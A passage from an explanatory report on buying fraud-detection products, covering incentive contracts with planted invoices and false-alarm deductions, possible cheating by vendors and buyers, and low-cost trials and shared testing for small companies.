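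A better contract ties the vendor's pay to both missed fraud and false alarms. The company could plant 20 false invoices a month, pay the vendor $50 for each one the product flags, and deduct $1.25 for each false alarm. Both amounts are a tenth of the costs in the example, if the 20 planted invoices represent its $10,000 of attempted fraud.

| Product | Average payment for catches | Deduction for false alarms | Monthly bonus |
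|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Flags everything | $1,000 | $5,000 | −$4,000 |
| Product A | $960 | $750 | $210 |
| Product B | $910 | $75 | $835 |
| Product C | $620 | $10 | $610 |

Like the fee that Takáts wanted banks to pay for each report, the deduction penalizes whoever raises a weak alert.

Either side could still cheat. The vendor might train its product on the planted invoices unless they change every month. The buyer might lower its bill by recording genuine alerts as false. An outsider could recheck a random fifth of the alerts, as the engineering colleges did with the auditors' readings in Gujarat.

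### Small buyers and small vendors

A company with one bookkeeper can't do all of this. One telecommunications security chief told Debate Security that each detailed set of product tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a small company can run 30 false invoices through a product during a free trial, which might take an afternoon. Thirty invoices are too few to prove a product is good, but they would expose one like Product C, which would miss about 11. If the company first limits what its agent may pay and to whom, the owner may be able to check the few exceptions without buying a monitor.

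Small buyers can also share the cost of a thorough test. If testing several products costs $300,000, a hundred members of a trade association could each pay $3,000. Some companies will wait for others to pay and then ask for the results, so the association may have to limit the results to members at first.

Tough terms could favour large vendors, which have lawyers to negotiate contracts and engineers to support trials. A start-up with ten customers can't run a different trial for each of them, and even Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks decided that MITRE's test took too much work. But buyers who can't judge quality already favour large vendors, and several of Debate Security's interviewees repeated the saying that nobody gets fired for buying IBM. A blind trial gives an unknown company a chance to beat a famous one on results.

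The terms a buyer insists on affect which vendors can compete. Rich companies can more easily accept unlimited liability and provide a long list of certificates. A trial that the buyer runs itself, with records in a standard format, requires little from any vendor, and the buyer can pay participants a small fee.

A large vendor may refuse to change its standard contract for a small customer. A start-up is more likely to agree, but also more likely to close or be bought by a competitor. If the customer can win only two concessions, it should ask for the raw logs and a short notice period, so that it can test the product on its own records and leave if the results are bad.
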